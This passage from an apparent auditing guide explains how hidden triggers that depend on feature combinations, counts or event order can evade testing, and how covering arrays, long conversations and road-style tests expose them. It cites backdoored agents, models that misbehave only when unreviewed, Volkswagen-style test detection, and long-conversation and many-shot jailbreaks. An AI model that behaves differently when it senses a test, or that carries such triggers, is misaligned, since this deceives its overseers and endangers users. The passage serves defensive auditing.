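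Accidental triggers also tend to be less reliable than planted ones. The evaluators used optimisation to search for small patches that would change the traffic-sign models' answers. The planted triggers worked almost always, but none of the patches found by the search worked more than 80% of the time, except those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. Small patches of random noise rarely reached a 10% success rate. An auditor who tries arbitrary patches would therefore miss most of these weaknesses, though a deliberate search can find them.

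*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, documents a probably accidental case in a language model. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the background instructions, most of which described who the code was for. They ran each combination five times, for 30,250 responses, and had another AI model judge the security of the code.

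With no such description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. None of these details was relevant to the coding tasks.

The Tibet example combines a control system with a mention of Tibet, but it is weak evidence of a combination trigger. CrowdStrike gives no separate rates for a control system elsewhere or for Tibet without a control system, so the mention of Tibet may account for the whole increase. The example is more useful for showing a behaviour that no single output can reveal, because vulnerable programs are common without the political context and most programs written with it have no serious flaws.

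A random audit would barely detect such a shift. If one coding request in 1,000 mentioned a sensitive topic and had the higher rate, the overall share of vulnerable programs would rise from 19% to 19.008%. The auditor has to compare groups, and would need about 400 programs in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. CrowdStrike had 250 programs per description. With 121 descriptions, about six would reach that significance level by chance alone, although chance is a less likely explanation when the raised rates involve several related topics.

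The AI judge agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled responses. Its error rate is about as large as the increase, but errors equally common in both groups would shrink the difference between them, not create it.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. An auditor would notice these refusals much more easily than a higher rate of security flaws, but only if a test mentioned the group.

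CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese content rules led it to associate certain names with negative traits, which then affected unrelated work. The company says it lacks the information to confirm this. It also acknowledges that political topics were fairly easy to anticipate and that other models may react to their own trigger words. An auditor testing coding ability would have little reason to mention Tibet unless they already suspected a political bias.

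## Triggers that depend on repetition or elapsed turns

The pharmacy's dangerous combination fits into a single message, so an auditor who sends enough separate messages will eventually find it. But separate messages may never set off a trigger that depends on a count. Suppose the assistant starts recommending excessive doses once a customer has used the word "syrup" in five messages. The fifth message can have the same text as the first and differ only in the conversation before it.

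The software normally resends the whole conversation to the model with each new message, so the model can in effect recount the uses of "syrup" every time it replies. If the auditor opens a new conversation for each prompt, the count never gets past one, even after 10,000 prompts. Running one prompt five times in separate conversations doesn't help either, because the count restarts in each one.

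If the trigger is a turn number, a test can meet it only by running a conversation to that turn, and one such conversation is enough.

### Short tests and long tests

Suppose that "syrup" appears in 1% of turns, at most once a turn, and independently from one turn to the next. The chance that a conversation of n turns contains at least five appearances is then:

P = sum over k from 5 to n of C(n, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(n − k)

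C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k turns out of n. The last column of the table shows the result if the auditor uses 10,000 turns for each conversation length.

| Turns per conversation | Chance that one conversation meets the trigger | Chance that 10,000 turns meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | Exactly zero | Exactly zero |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10^-8 | 0.002% |
| 50 | 0.00015 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.0034 | 29% |
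| 200 | 0.05 | 93% |
| 500 | 0.56 | Almost 100% |

Doubling the number of conversations roughly doubles a small chance of setting off the trigger, but doubling their length from 50 to 100 turns raises the chance per conversation more than twentyfold, because 100 turns contain many more sets of five than 50 do.

Long conversations require more reading per turn, however. If the model has to read the whole conversation before each reply, a 100-turn conversation means reading 5,050 turns (1 + 2 + ... + 100), and a 10-turn conversation means reading 55. For the same amount of reading, the auditor could run about 92 short conversations. Together these would have about a two-in-a-million chance of meeting the trigger, so the single long conversation is still about 1,500 times as likely to meet it. The judge would also have 100 answers to check instead of 920.

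The loss of variety is a more serious problem. As *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* points out, longer test conversations leave room for fewer and less diverse cases within a fixed budget. If a customer's language, patient and pasted documents stay the same throughout a conversation, 100 long conversations give the auditor only 100 chances to meet the pharmacy's original combination, and the probability of meeting it falls from 14% to about 0.15%. An auditor who worries about both kinds of trigger therefore needs many short conversations and a few very long ones.

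A more efficient way to build up a count is to send the same message repeatedly within one conversation. This raises the count of every word in the message at once, so the auditor does not have to guess which word matters. With 10,000 turns, the auditor can send 2,000 different messages five times each. About 20 of them will contain "syrup", so the test will almost certainly set off the trigger. The test fails if the trigger needs six appearances or counts only distinct messages.

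### The Therac-25

A counter played a part in the Therac-25 accidents, one of the best-known series of accidents in computing. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, and a turntable put different equipment in the beam's path for each. Only 11 machines were installed, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

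The last of these happened at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, to a patient who was due to receive 86 rads. The operator had turned the turntable to a position used for lining up the patient, and then gave the "set" command to return it to the treatment position. During each setup, the software ran a test routine several hundred times, and every pass added one to a variable called Class3. The software checked the position of the collimator, a part that shapes the beam, only when Class3 was not zero.

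Leveson and Turner explain that Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only the values 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command just as this happened, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads over two attempts, and died that April from complications related to the overdose. AECL fixed the fault by setting Class3 to a constant nonzero value on every pass.

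The variable passed through zero during ordinary setups without causing harm, because the accident also required a "set" command at that moment. If "set" commands arrived at random, about one in 256 would coincide with the zero, and a tester would need to give about 770 of them for a 95% chance of triggering the fault. Investigators could not reproduce the accident, and AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it found the software flaw.

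A different fault, which depended on order and timing, caused two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, moved to the bottom of the screen, noticed the mistake, went back to change the entry to "e" for electrons, and returned to the bottom, all within about eight seconds. The software took about that long to set the machine's magnets, but it checked for edits only during the first part of that time. The correction reached the screen and the turntable but not other settings. Simulations suggest that the first patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the intended 180.

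After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the error, and the clinic put it back into service. Leveson and Turner report that after the second accident, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator and found that the error depended on the speed of editing. The physicist had to practise to type fast enough. An AECL engineer then failed to reproduce the error until the physicist explained that the procedure had to be done quickly. The operator had picked up that speed through experience, and the clinic had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident.

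AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that this meant "2,700 hours of use". Hours of use provide little evidence about a fault that needs an action at a precise moment. Leveson and Turner quote Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration, who noted that the machines had run for thousands of hours without accident and concluded that testing was unlikely to find every error of this kind. Miller's answer was to prevent catastrophic results when errors do occur. AECL's eventual corrections included a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse.

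The older Therac-20 contained the same editing fault, but its separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault only blew fuses. This happened up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and then not at all for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. A very fast operator in Texas and beginners in Chicago had triggered the same fault, and a test based on typical operators would have included neither.

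### Bing Chat and other early cases

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive, or provoke replies that were unhelpful or not in the intended tone. It suggested that this happened because a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's questions.

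Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation after each session. Only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages. In a follow-up, *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft described such sessions as "not something we would typically find with internal testing".

If the pharmacy's assistant had 10 million conversations a day, the same share would mean 100,000 conversations with at least 50 messages, or 25 turns if customer and assistant alternate. In these conversations alone, the "syrup" trigger would be met about once every two days.

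Other early cases depended on quantity within a prompt. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly could make it output text memorised from its training data. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a prompt containing many invented examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests could overcome a model's refusals, although a few such examples usually could not. A test with only a few repetitions or examples would have missed both effects. These models are now several generations old, and developers have had time to respond to these failures.

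### Recent measurements

More recent experiments show that conversation length still matters. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. They tested three open-weight models on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The conversations ran to 51 replies, whereas most multi-turn benchmarks stop after three to ten turns. A safety classifier judged every reply, and the table shows the share it judged safe.

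| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came in the first six replies, so even a fairly short conversation would have exposed it. When behaviour declines gradually like this, an auditor can see the start of the trend even in a conversation too short to show the worst behaviour. With a strict count trigger, the auditor would see no sign of it even on the turn before it activates.

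The experiment does not show that length itself caused the decline, because requests and the model's earlier concessions also accumulate as a conversation continues. Increasingly explicit requests are an unlikely explanation, since the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time while the replies became less safe. But a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim, and Salmani and Lewis tested only two requests with one automated judge.

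*SafeMT* (2025) found a similar trend in models that accept images as well as text. Harmful responses generally became more common as dialogues grew from a single prompt to eight turns. Reminding the models of safety policies during the dialogue helped.

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of length in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave AI agents harmful and harmless tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of filler, in most cases random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

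GPT-4.1-nano's higher refusal rate did not necessarily reflect better judgement. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, so the filler had damaged its general ability, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals. With 800,000 tokens of filler, the model refused less often than with 200,000, so an auditor who tested only the shortest and longest contexts could have missed the peak in between.

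Context length can also affect how models respond to harmless questions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions that assumed something false. Claude Haiku never refused to answer them in a context of 2,000 tokens, but refused 89.6% of the time at 128,000 tokens. It did not become more likely to go along with the false assumption.

In *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), the effect of conversation length on truthfulness differed between models. One model became less accurate and less likely to admit ignorance in longer conversations, but only when they contained misleading content. A DeepSeek model given misleading content admitted ignorance more often as conversations grew longer, and was no less accurate. The first model's weakness depended on both length and content, so neither long harmless conversations nor short misleading ones would have revealed it.

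### Searching for the counter in a chip

Chip engineers can find some counters long before they reach their target. The timebombs described earlier never repeat a value without a reset, and never run through all their values without activating. Trippel and colleagues built Bomberman to search for this pattern in a circuit's registers, the small storage units that hold its bits.

Bomberman first flags every register as suspicious, along with every group of connected registers that could work together as a counter. It includes groups because an attacker can split a count across several registers that each repeat values even though their combination does not. Bomberman then tracks the values during ordinary test simulations. It clears any register or group that repeats a value or takes every possible value, and engineers inspect the rest.

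A small register soon runs through all its values, but a 32-bit register has more than four billion. The researchers dealt with this by running the same tests twice without a reset in between. In the encryption circuit, for example, they performed 75 random encryptions and then repeated them. Registers that only held data took the same values again, so Bomberman ruled them out as possible triggers. A counter would have moved on to new values.

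Trippel and colleagues implanted six kinds of timebomb in each of four designs: an encryption accelerator, a communications module and two processors. Bomberman found all of them in simulations of less than a million clock cycles. It produced no false positives in the first two designs, three in one processor and 13 in the other, for a false positive rate below 1.2%. Three of the 13 were legitimate timers or performance counters, and the other ten kept a constant value throughout the tests. The analysis took at most 11 minutes on a laptop.

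The perfect detection rate follows from the method, since Bomberman clears only registers that break the definition of a timebomb. It can still miss a harmful counter that falls outside the definition, and would probably have missed the Therac-25's Class3. That counter ran through all 256 values during a single setup and then started again, so Bomberman's rules would have classed it as harmless. It was dangerous when one of its values coincided with an operator's command.

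### Resetting before the count is reached

Another defence does not require finding the counter. Waksman and colleagues proposed verifying that a chip behaves correctly for a set period, called the *validation epoch*, and then cutting its power at shorter intervals throughout its use. If engineers have verified ten seconds of operation and the chip restarts every nine, a counter that advances with the clock cannot count further than it did during verification.

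Trippel and colleagues note that periodic resets are reliable only against timebombs that count in regular steps at regular intervals. An irregular counter, such as one that rises whenever a device interrupts the processor, might advance ten times during the validation epoch and thousands of times in a busy period of the same length.

Bing's five-turn limit was a similar reset, because clearing the conversation also cleared any count it contained. An auditor could test conversations up to the limit and know that no customer would go beyond it. But a limit on turns does not necessarily limit repetition within a turn. If the "syrup" trigger counted every use of the word, a customer could set it off in a single message, so the operator would also have to limit the length of the text.

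Resets also make a product less useful. Bing's users asked for longer conversations, and Microsoft first raised the limit to six turns. By June 2023 it was 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. A 30-turn conversation is more than 100,000 times as likely as a five-turn one to reach the count that sets off the "syrup" trigger. Each time a company raises such a limit, it needs to test the newly permitted lengths.

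### When the count has no fixed place

Bomberman depends on listing every place where a circuit could store a count. A language model has no register that holds the count, because the evidence for it is spread over the text of the conversation. The model's activations change as the conversation grows even without a trigger, so a search for values that never repeat would flag almost everything.

Repeating a test without a reset is easier to apply to models. An auditor can ask the same question at intervals in a long conversation and compare the answers. If the recommended dose changes at the ninth repetition although nothing relevant has changed, the auditor has a reason to investigate. This is weaker evidence than a chip engineer gets, because harmless models also respond to repetition. A model may shorten its answer, or assume that the customer was unhappy with the previous one.

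Unlike chip engineers, auditors of language models can often write the history themselves instead of running a whole conversation, because the history is text. An auditor can place the same final question after invented histories of 5, 50 and 500 turns, and generate only one new reply for each. The model reads each history once, so a 100-turn test requires about 100 turns of reading, instead of the 5,050 required when the model rereads the history at every turn. Hadeliya and colleagues used a similar shortcut in their filler experiments. The method checks only the last turn, so it can miss a behaviour that appears at the fifth use of a word and then stops. Invented replies may also differ from those the model would have written, and a trigger could depend on that difference.

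If software saves notes between sessions, an agent could keep a running count in a file, where an auditor could read it. But opening a new conversation would no longer reset the count, so the operator would have to erase the notes. The auditor would also have to carry the notes from one test to the next to let a count build up.

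## Triggers that depend on order

A trigger can also depend on the order of events in a conversation. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant recommends an excessive dose only if a customer mentions an allergy (A), then switches to another medicine (S), and then asks for a dose (D). The auditor writes two test conversations, one in the order A, D, S and the other in the order S, D, A. Both contain all three events, and between them they cover each pair of events in both orders. For example, A comes before S in the first conversation and after it in the second. But neither conversation follows the order A, S, D, so the assistant's answers are all sound.

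### The chance of one particular order

A set of t events can happen in t! orders, where t! is t × (t − 1) × ... × 1. If all orders are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/t!.

| Events in the trigger | Chance of the right order | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Three | 1 in 6 | 17 |
| Four | 1 in 24 | 71 |
| Five | 1 in 120 | 358 |
| Six | 1 in 720 | About 2,160 |

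These numbers are small because every test is assumed to contain all the events. If three independent events each appear in 1% of conversations, only one conversation in six million has all three in the right order, so the auditor needs about 18 million conversations instead of 17 tests.

Events in real customer conversations don't occur in random order either. If the website asks about allergies on its first page, nearly every conversation begins with A. A sample of real conversations could therefore include one order thousands of times and never include another.

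### Building a sequence covering array

The auditor usually doesn't know which events matter. With ten candidate events, a trigger could be any of 720 three-event orders (10 × 9 × 8), and there are 3,628,800 ways to order all ten. A *sequence covering array* is a short list of orderings that covers all the smaller orders. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*, by Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, defines it as a table in which each row orders all the events, and each of the t! orders of any t events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between. *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) traces the idea much further back, to mathematical work by Spencer in the 1970s.

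For t = 2, any ordering and its reverse are enough, as in the auditor's two conversations. Covering three-event orders takes more rows. Adding a fourth event to the example, the customer pasting a table (P), gives 24 three-event orders (4 × 3 × 2). Each row of four events contains four of these orders, one for each event left out, so the array needs at least six rows to cover them all.

You can build the array by hand by listing the 24 orders, writing down any first row and crossing off the four orders it contains. You then look for a row whose four orders are all still on the list, and repeat. With some trial and error, this produces six rows. The array below is an example from Kuhn and colleagues with the letters changed.

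| Test | Order of events | Three-event orders it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A P S D | APS, APD, ASD, PSD |
| 2 | S A D P | SAD, SAP, SDP, ADP |
| 3 | S P D A | SPD, SPA, SDA, PDA |
| 4 | D A S P | DAS, DAP, DSP, ASP |
| 5 | D P S A | DPS, DPA, DSA, PSA |
| 6 | P A D S | PAD, PAS, PDS, ADS |

Every order appears exactly once. The dangerous order, A, S, D, appears in the first test, where the pasted table comes between the allergy and the switch.

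For larger sets, Kuhn and colleagues use a program that generates many random orderings, keeps the one that covers the most missing three-event orders, adds its reverse, and repeats. A random ordering contains any given three-event order with probability 1/6, so on average it covers a sixth of the missing orders, and the best available ordering does at least as well. The number of missing orders therefore shrinks by a constant fraction each time, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of events. *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) reports the test counts below.

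| Events | Possible orderings | Tests to cover every three-event order | Tests to cover every four-event order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 10 | 36 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 12 | 50 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 | 66 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 22 | 120 |
| 80 | 7 × 10^118 | 42 | 250 |

Other researchers have since found smaller arrays. Brain, Erdem and colleagues used a logic solver to cover all three-event orders of six events in eight tests, and proved that seven are not enough (*Event-Sequence Testing using Answer-Set Programming*). *Sequence Covering Arrays* (Chee, Colbourn and colleagues, 2013) lists a construction for 80 events with 18 tests instead of 42.

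Random orderings can also cover every three-event order, but it takes more of them. By a formula that Chee and colleagues give, ten random orderings of six events miss about 19 of the 120 three-event orders on average, but 43 have at least a 95% chance of missing none. An auditor who can run 43 conversations almost as easily as ten gains little from the array except certainty that every order is covered. Running fewer tests matters much more when each one takes hours.

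### The Air Force's laptop

Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a US Air Force system that connected a laptop to several other devices and was slow to test. Each test had eight steps: starting the laptop, opening an application, running a scan and connecting five devices. Experience had shown that some devices could fail if their partner devices were absent at startup. About 7,000 of the 40,320 possible orders were valid and meaningfully different, and testing each one required a person to connect the devices by hand.

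The testers left out the startup step and began with a 12-row array for the other seven steps. In six rows, the scan came before the application was open, which is impossible. They repaired two of these rows by swapping neighbouring steps and replaced the other four with ten valid variants, so the final array had 18 tests. Kuhn and colleagues report that the tests exposed several errors that depended on the order of more than two events, which a two-row array would have missed. They do not report how many errors there were, or how many a similar number of random orderings would have found.

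Patching a finished array wastes tests. Brain and colleagues instead gave the solver the rules about the application and the scan from the start, and the minimum number of tests for all eight steps rose only from eight to nine. The extra test is needed because a test that must keep some events in a fixed order can cover fewer of the remaining orders. The nine tests are not exactly comparable with the Air Force's 18, which also varied which USB port each of three devices used.

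### Order faults in mobile apps

An array that covers three-event orders is useful only if triggers rarely need more than three events. In *Black-Box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays*, Ratliff (2018) examined 592 reports of security flaws in Android and attributed 49 of them, about 8%, to sequences of events. One flaw took three events: switching to a guest account, changing the Wi-Fi settings and switching back to the owner's account, where the guest's changes remained.

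By Ratliff's count, three-event arrays could have found about 90% of the 49 flaws, and four-event arrays all of them. However, most of the flaws needed only one event, so at most 24 depended on order. The sample is also small and includes only accidental faults that somebody had already found, and faults that need longer sequences are harder to find. It is weak evidence about planted triggers, because an attacker can choose a longer sequence.

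Ratliff then tried the method on two lock-screen apps without looking at their code. In one app, a 72-test array exposed a flaw in which opening the camera and then returning to the lock screen made the phone's home screen appear for a split second, which a tester could easily have missed. The same app had another flaw that required one action immediately after another. Ratliff judged that the array would probably not have caught it, because it does not guarantee that a given pair of events will ever occur back to back.

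Failures that require events to follow one another immediately may be unusual in ordinary software. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, in failure reports that involved sequences, the cause given was generally an earlier event, not necessarily the one just before the failure. Planted triggers can be stricter. *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025) describes a backdoored agent that continues its harmful behaviour only if each expected trigger appears at its step, in the right order, and returns to harmless behaviour if one is missing. A test row with the right events in the right order could therefore still fail to activate the backdoor if an unrelated event came between them.

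### Repetition and series of inputs

The original arrays use every event exactly once per test. They cannot represent a customer who switches medicine, asks for a dose and then switches back, because that takes two switches. *Towards Unified Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2016) describes a variation that lets tests repeat or omit events. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) reviews methods that generate valid sequences from a model of the system's states.

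Treating each message as a single event is also crude, because a message has several features. *Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) extends coverage to the order of combinations across a series of inputs. Suppose each message to the pharmacy either has or lacks four features: Portuguese, a child's dose, a pasted table and a mention of an allergy. The four features form six pairs, and each pair has four possible settings, which makes 24 combinations. An ordinary covering array can fit all 24 into six messages.

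If the auditor sends those six messages and then sends them again in the same conversation, every combination is followed at some point by every other combination and by itself, because the first is somewhere in the first six messages and the second is somewhere in the next six. Twelve messages therefore cover all 576 ordered pairs (24 × 24). Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker prove that s complete covering arrays in a row are necessary and sufficient to cover every order of s combinations. Five arrays, or 30 messages, would also repeat every combination at least five times, which covers some count triggers.

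The order of tests matters even when their content stays the same. In an example by Kuhn and colleagues, a program fails if it fills a file from the beginning and then tries to continue writing from where it stopped. Six tests that include both kinds of write miss the fault when "continue writing" comes before "write from the beginning", but find it when the tester swaps the two.

Covering every order of combinations takes more messages when the combinations must be consecutive. For an array of k messages, their method needs k^s + s − 1 messages to cover every order of s combinations in a row. With k = 6, that is 37 messages for two in a row and 218 for three, compared with 12 and 18 if other messages may come between. They argue that this stricter design would have exercised the Therac-25's editing fault, but acknowledge that they knew the flaw when they built the example.

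For a language model, the whole series has to run in one conversation. If the answers go wrong at message 200, the cause could be the conversation's length rather than the order of events. The auditor can check by replaying the suspected events in a short conversation, and then in a different order.

### An agent with six actions

Suppose the pharmacy chain also has an agent that can read a customer's record (R), search the medicines database (M), open a web page (W), save a note (N), change an order (O) and send an email (E). The agent can perform all six actions once each in 720 different orders, and there are 120 possible sequences of three different actions. The middle column below shows a ten-test array from Kuhn and colleagues, with their events replaced by the agent's actions.

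| Test | Original order | Order if O must come after R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R M W N O E | R M W N O E |
| 2 | E O N W M R | E R N W M O |
| 3 | N O E R M W | N R E O M W |
| 4 | W M R E O N | W M R E O N |
| 5 | M E R N W O | M E R N W O |
| 6 | O W N R E M | R W N O E M |
| 7 | R O E W M N | R O E W M N |
| 8 | N M W E O R | N M W E R O |
| 9 | W O R N M E | W R O N M E |
| 10 | E M N R O W | E M N R O W |
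| 11 | | E W N R O M |
| 12 | | R O N W E M |

An agent might leak personal data only when it opens a web page (W), then reads a record (R) and then sends an email (E). That order appears in tests 4, 6 and 9 of the original array. Other orders appear only once, such as W, N, R in test 6, so the auditor should run the array several times in case the trigger does not work on every run.

The ten tests can miss a trigger that depends on the order of four actions. Each test contains 15 four-action orders, so ten tests contain at most 150 of the 360. None contains the order M, W, R, E, for example. Covering all 360 takes at least 24 tests, and Chee and colleagues note that an array of exactly 24 tests exists.

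The right-hand column shows the effect of a constraint. Suppose the agent cannot change a customer's order until it has read that customer's record, because it needs the customer number. This rules out twelve of the 120 three-action orders, which the auditor can then ignore, but it also makes five of the ten tests impossible to run. Swapping O and R in those five makes them valid, but the ten tests then miss four of the 108 remaining orders (W, N, R; E, W, R; O, N, W; and O, W, E), which tests 11 and 12 add back.

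Ratliff used a simpler repair, which inserts the required action earlier and leaves the rest of the test unchanged. Test 2 would become E, R, O, N, W, M, R. There are still ten tests, but five are one action longer, so the total is 65 actions instead of 72. However, reading the record twice could affect the agent, and reading it early could prevent a trigger from firing if the record must remain unread until later.

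Letting a language model write the sequences may leave many orders untested. In *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025), programs written by language models covered far fewer of the possible pairs of consecutive calls than randomly generated programs did. With any set of sequences, the agent may also skip a step or add one of its own, so the auditor has to check which actions it took. *VeriGrey* (2026), a method for testing agents, records the name and arguments of every tool call in order, and an auditor could compare such a log with the planned sequence.

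Each of the six letters still covers events that can differ in important ways. Opening a web page counts as one event, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists page content, tool descriptions and the agent's permissions among the things a trigger can depend on. If the agent leaks data only after opening a page that contains a discount code, the auditor can run all ten tests with an ordinary page and miss the trigger. Splitting W into two events, one for each kind of page, would make seven events and require only 12 tests, but the auditor would first have to think of discount codes as a possible trigger.

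## Tests written from known examples, and auditing agents

An auditor who lists features or events before writing any tests can check which combinations the tests contain. Many test writers start from examples of failure instead. The pharmacy's auditor, for example, remembered an earlier assistant that did badly in Portuguese and added 1,000 Portuguese questions. Even if no two of those questions share a sentence, nearly all of them may test the same thing.

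### Variants of one example

Suppose the failure the auditor remembers involved a customer who wrote in Portuguese and asked, in the first message, how much of a painkiller to take. The auditor asks a language model for 1,000 variants. The model changes the symptoms, the wording and the customer's mood, and sometimes makes the patient a child. The table groups the results by six factors.

| Factor | Possible values | Values in the 1,000 variants |
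|---|---|---|
| Language | English, Portuguese, Spanish, Polish | Portuguese |
| Patient | Adult, child, pregnant woman | Adult, child |
| Pasted material | None, table, doctor's letter | None |
| Position of the question | First message, messages 2 to 5, message 6 or later | First message |
| Customer record | None, one prescription, several prescriptions | None |
| Tone | Calm, worried, angry | Calm, worried, angry |

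The six factors have 972 possible combinations (4 × 3^5). The variants contain six of them, with an average of 167 prompts per combination. If the auditor had picked every value at random, 1,000 prompts would have contained about 625 different combinations. The variants also contain only 32 of the 150 possible pairs of values, a 2-way coverage of 21%.

The test set lacks the dangerous combination of Portuguese, a child's dose and a pasted table, although many of its prompts meet two of the three conditions. New examples help only if they differ in structure. If the auditor added similar failures in the other three languages, the test set would still contain only 24 of the 972 combinations.

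Variants are still useful for checking a known fault. If the new assistant shares the old one's weakness, a few dozen reworded questions will probably expose it. They will also show whether a later fix depends on the exact wording. But 1,000 good answers are strong evidence about only six combinations, and very weak evidence about the other 966.

### Conditions that never change

Four of the six factors have the same value in every variant. A trigger that needs a different value for any of those four can't activate in this test set, just as a trigger at the eighth question can't activate when every test is a single message.

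The table shows these four constants, but others are harder to notice because nobody thinks of them as factors. For example, test prompts may all use invented names such as Jane Doe, contain no typing errors and come from a single account. If the assistant misbehaves only when a name matches a real customer's record, none of these prompts will trigger the misbehaviour.

Constant test conditions can also let a system recognise that it is being tested. The system can then behave well in the test and differently everywhere else. In that case, the trigger is the absence of those conditions, so almost every real user activates it.

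### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a trigger of this kind. Regulators usually measure a car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn. According to *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, the car follows a fixed speed profile, and the rules also set the laboratory temperature and the condition of the vehicle. The US FTP-75 cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. Regulators publish these details so that independent laboratories can repeat the test, but this also gives manufacturers an exact description of it.

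Volkswagen's software used measurements such as time and distance travelled to detect emissions tests. When it did not detect a test, it reduced the emission controls. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the probability of activation was close to zero on the dynamometer. The official test missed the trigger even though that probability was close to one on the road.

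Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the gap by testing cars on the road. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California, including highways, city streets and mountain roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed the FTP-75 cycle in a state laboratory, emitting about half the limit or less. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies both cars as Volkswagens.

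Even road tests could have missed the problem if they had been too uniform. Thompson and colleagues drove the second car for nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads.

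The measurements showed a difference but did not explain it, because the road differed from the laboratory in many ways. Cold engines were not the cause, since the engines were already warm during the road tests. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond their three cars. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, 16 months after their report. By then, the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service.

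Contag and colleagues later looked for the cause in the software that controls the engines. They found potential cheating code in 406 of 926 versions, and a separate timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, which amounts to a count trigger. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, said in a UC San Diego news release that dynamometer testing was no longer enough.

The pharmacy's auditor can run the equivalent of the road test by replaying real conversations, with their history, names and typing errors, and comparing the failure rate with that of the written tests. To find out which difference matters, the auditor can then vary the constants independently. If each of ten constants changes in a random half of 1,000 tests, any given three changes will occur together in about 125 of them. This method needs few tests, but it works only for constants the auditor has noticed.

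A language model can learn a trigger much like Volkswagen's. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models that each misbehaved only when their standing instructions said that nobody reviewed the replies. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers, for example. The researchers then collected 100 replies from every model to each of ten standard probes. The hidden behaviours appeared no more often in these models than in five controls without them. The probes were questions about the models' habits and did not recreate the instruction that triggered the behaviour.

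### Gaps in the tests for AI agents

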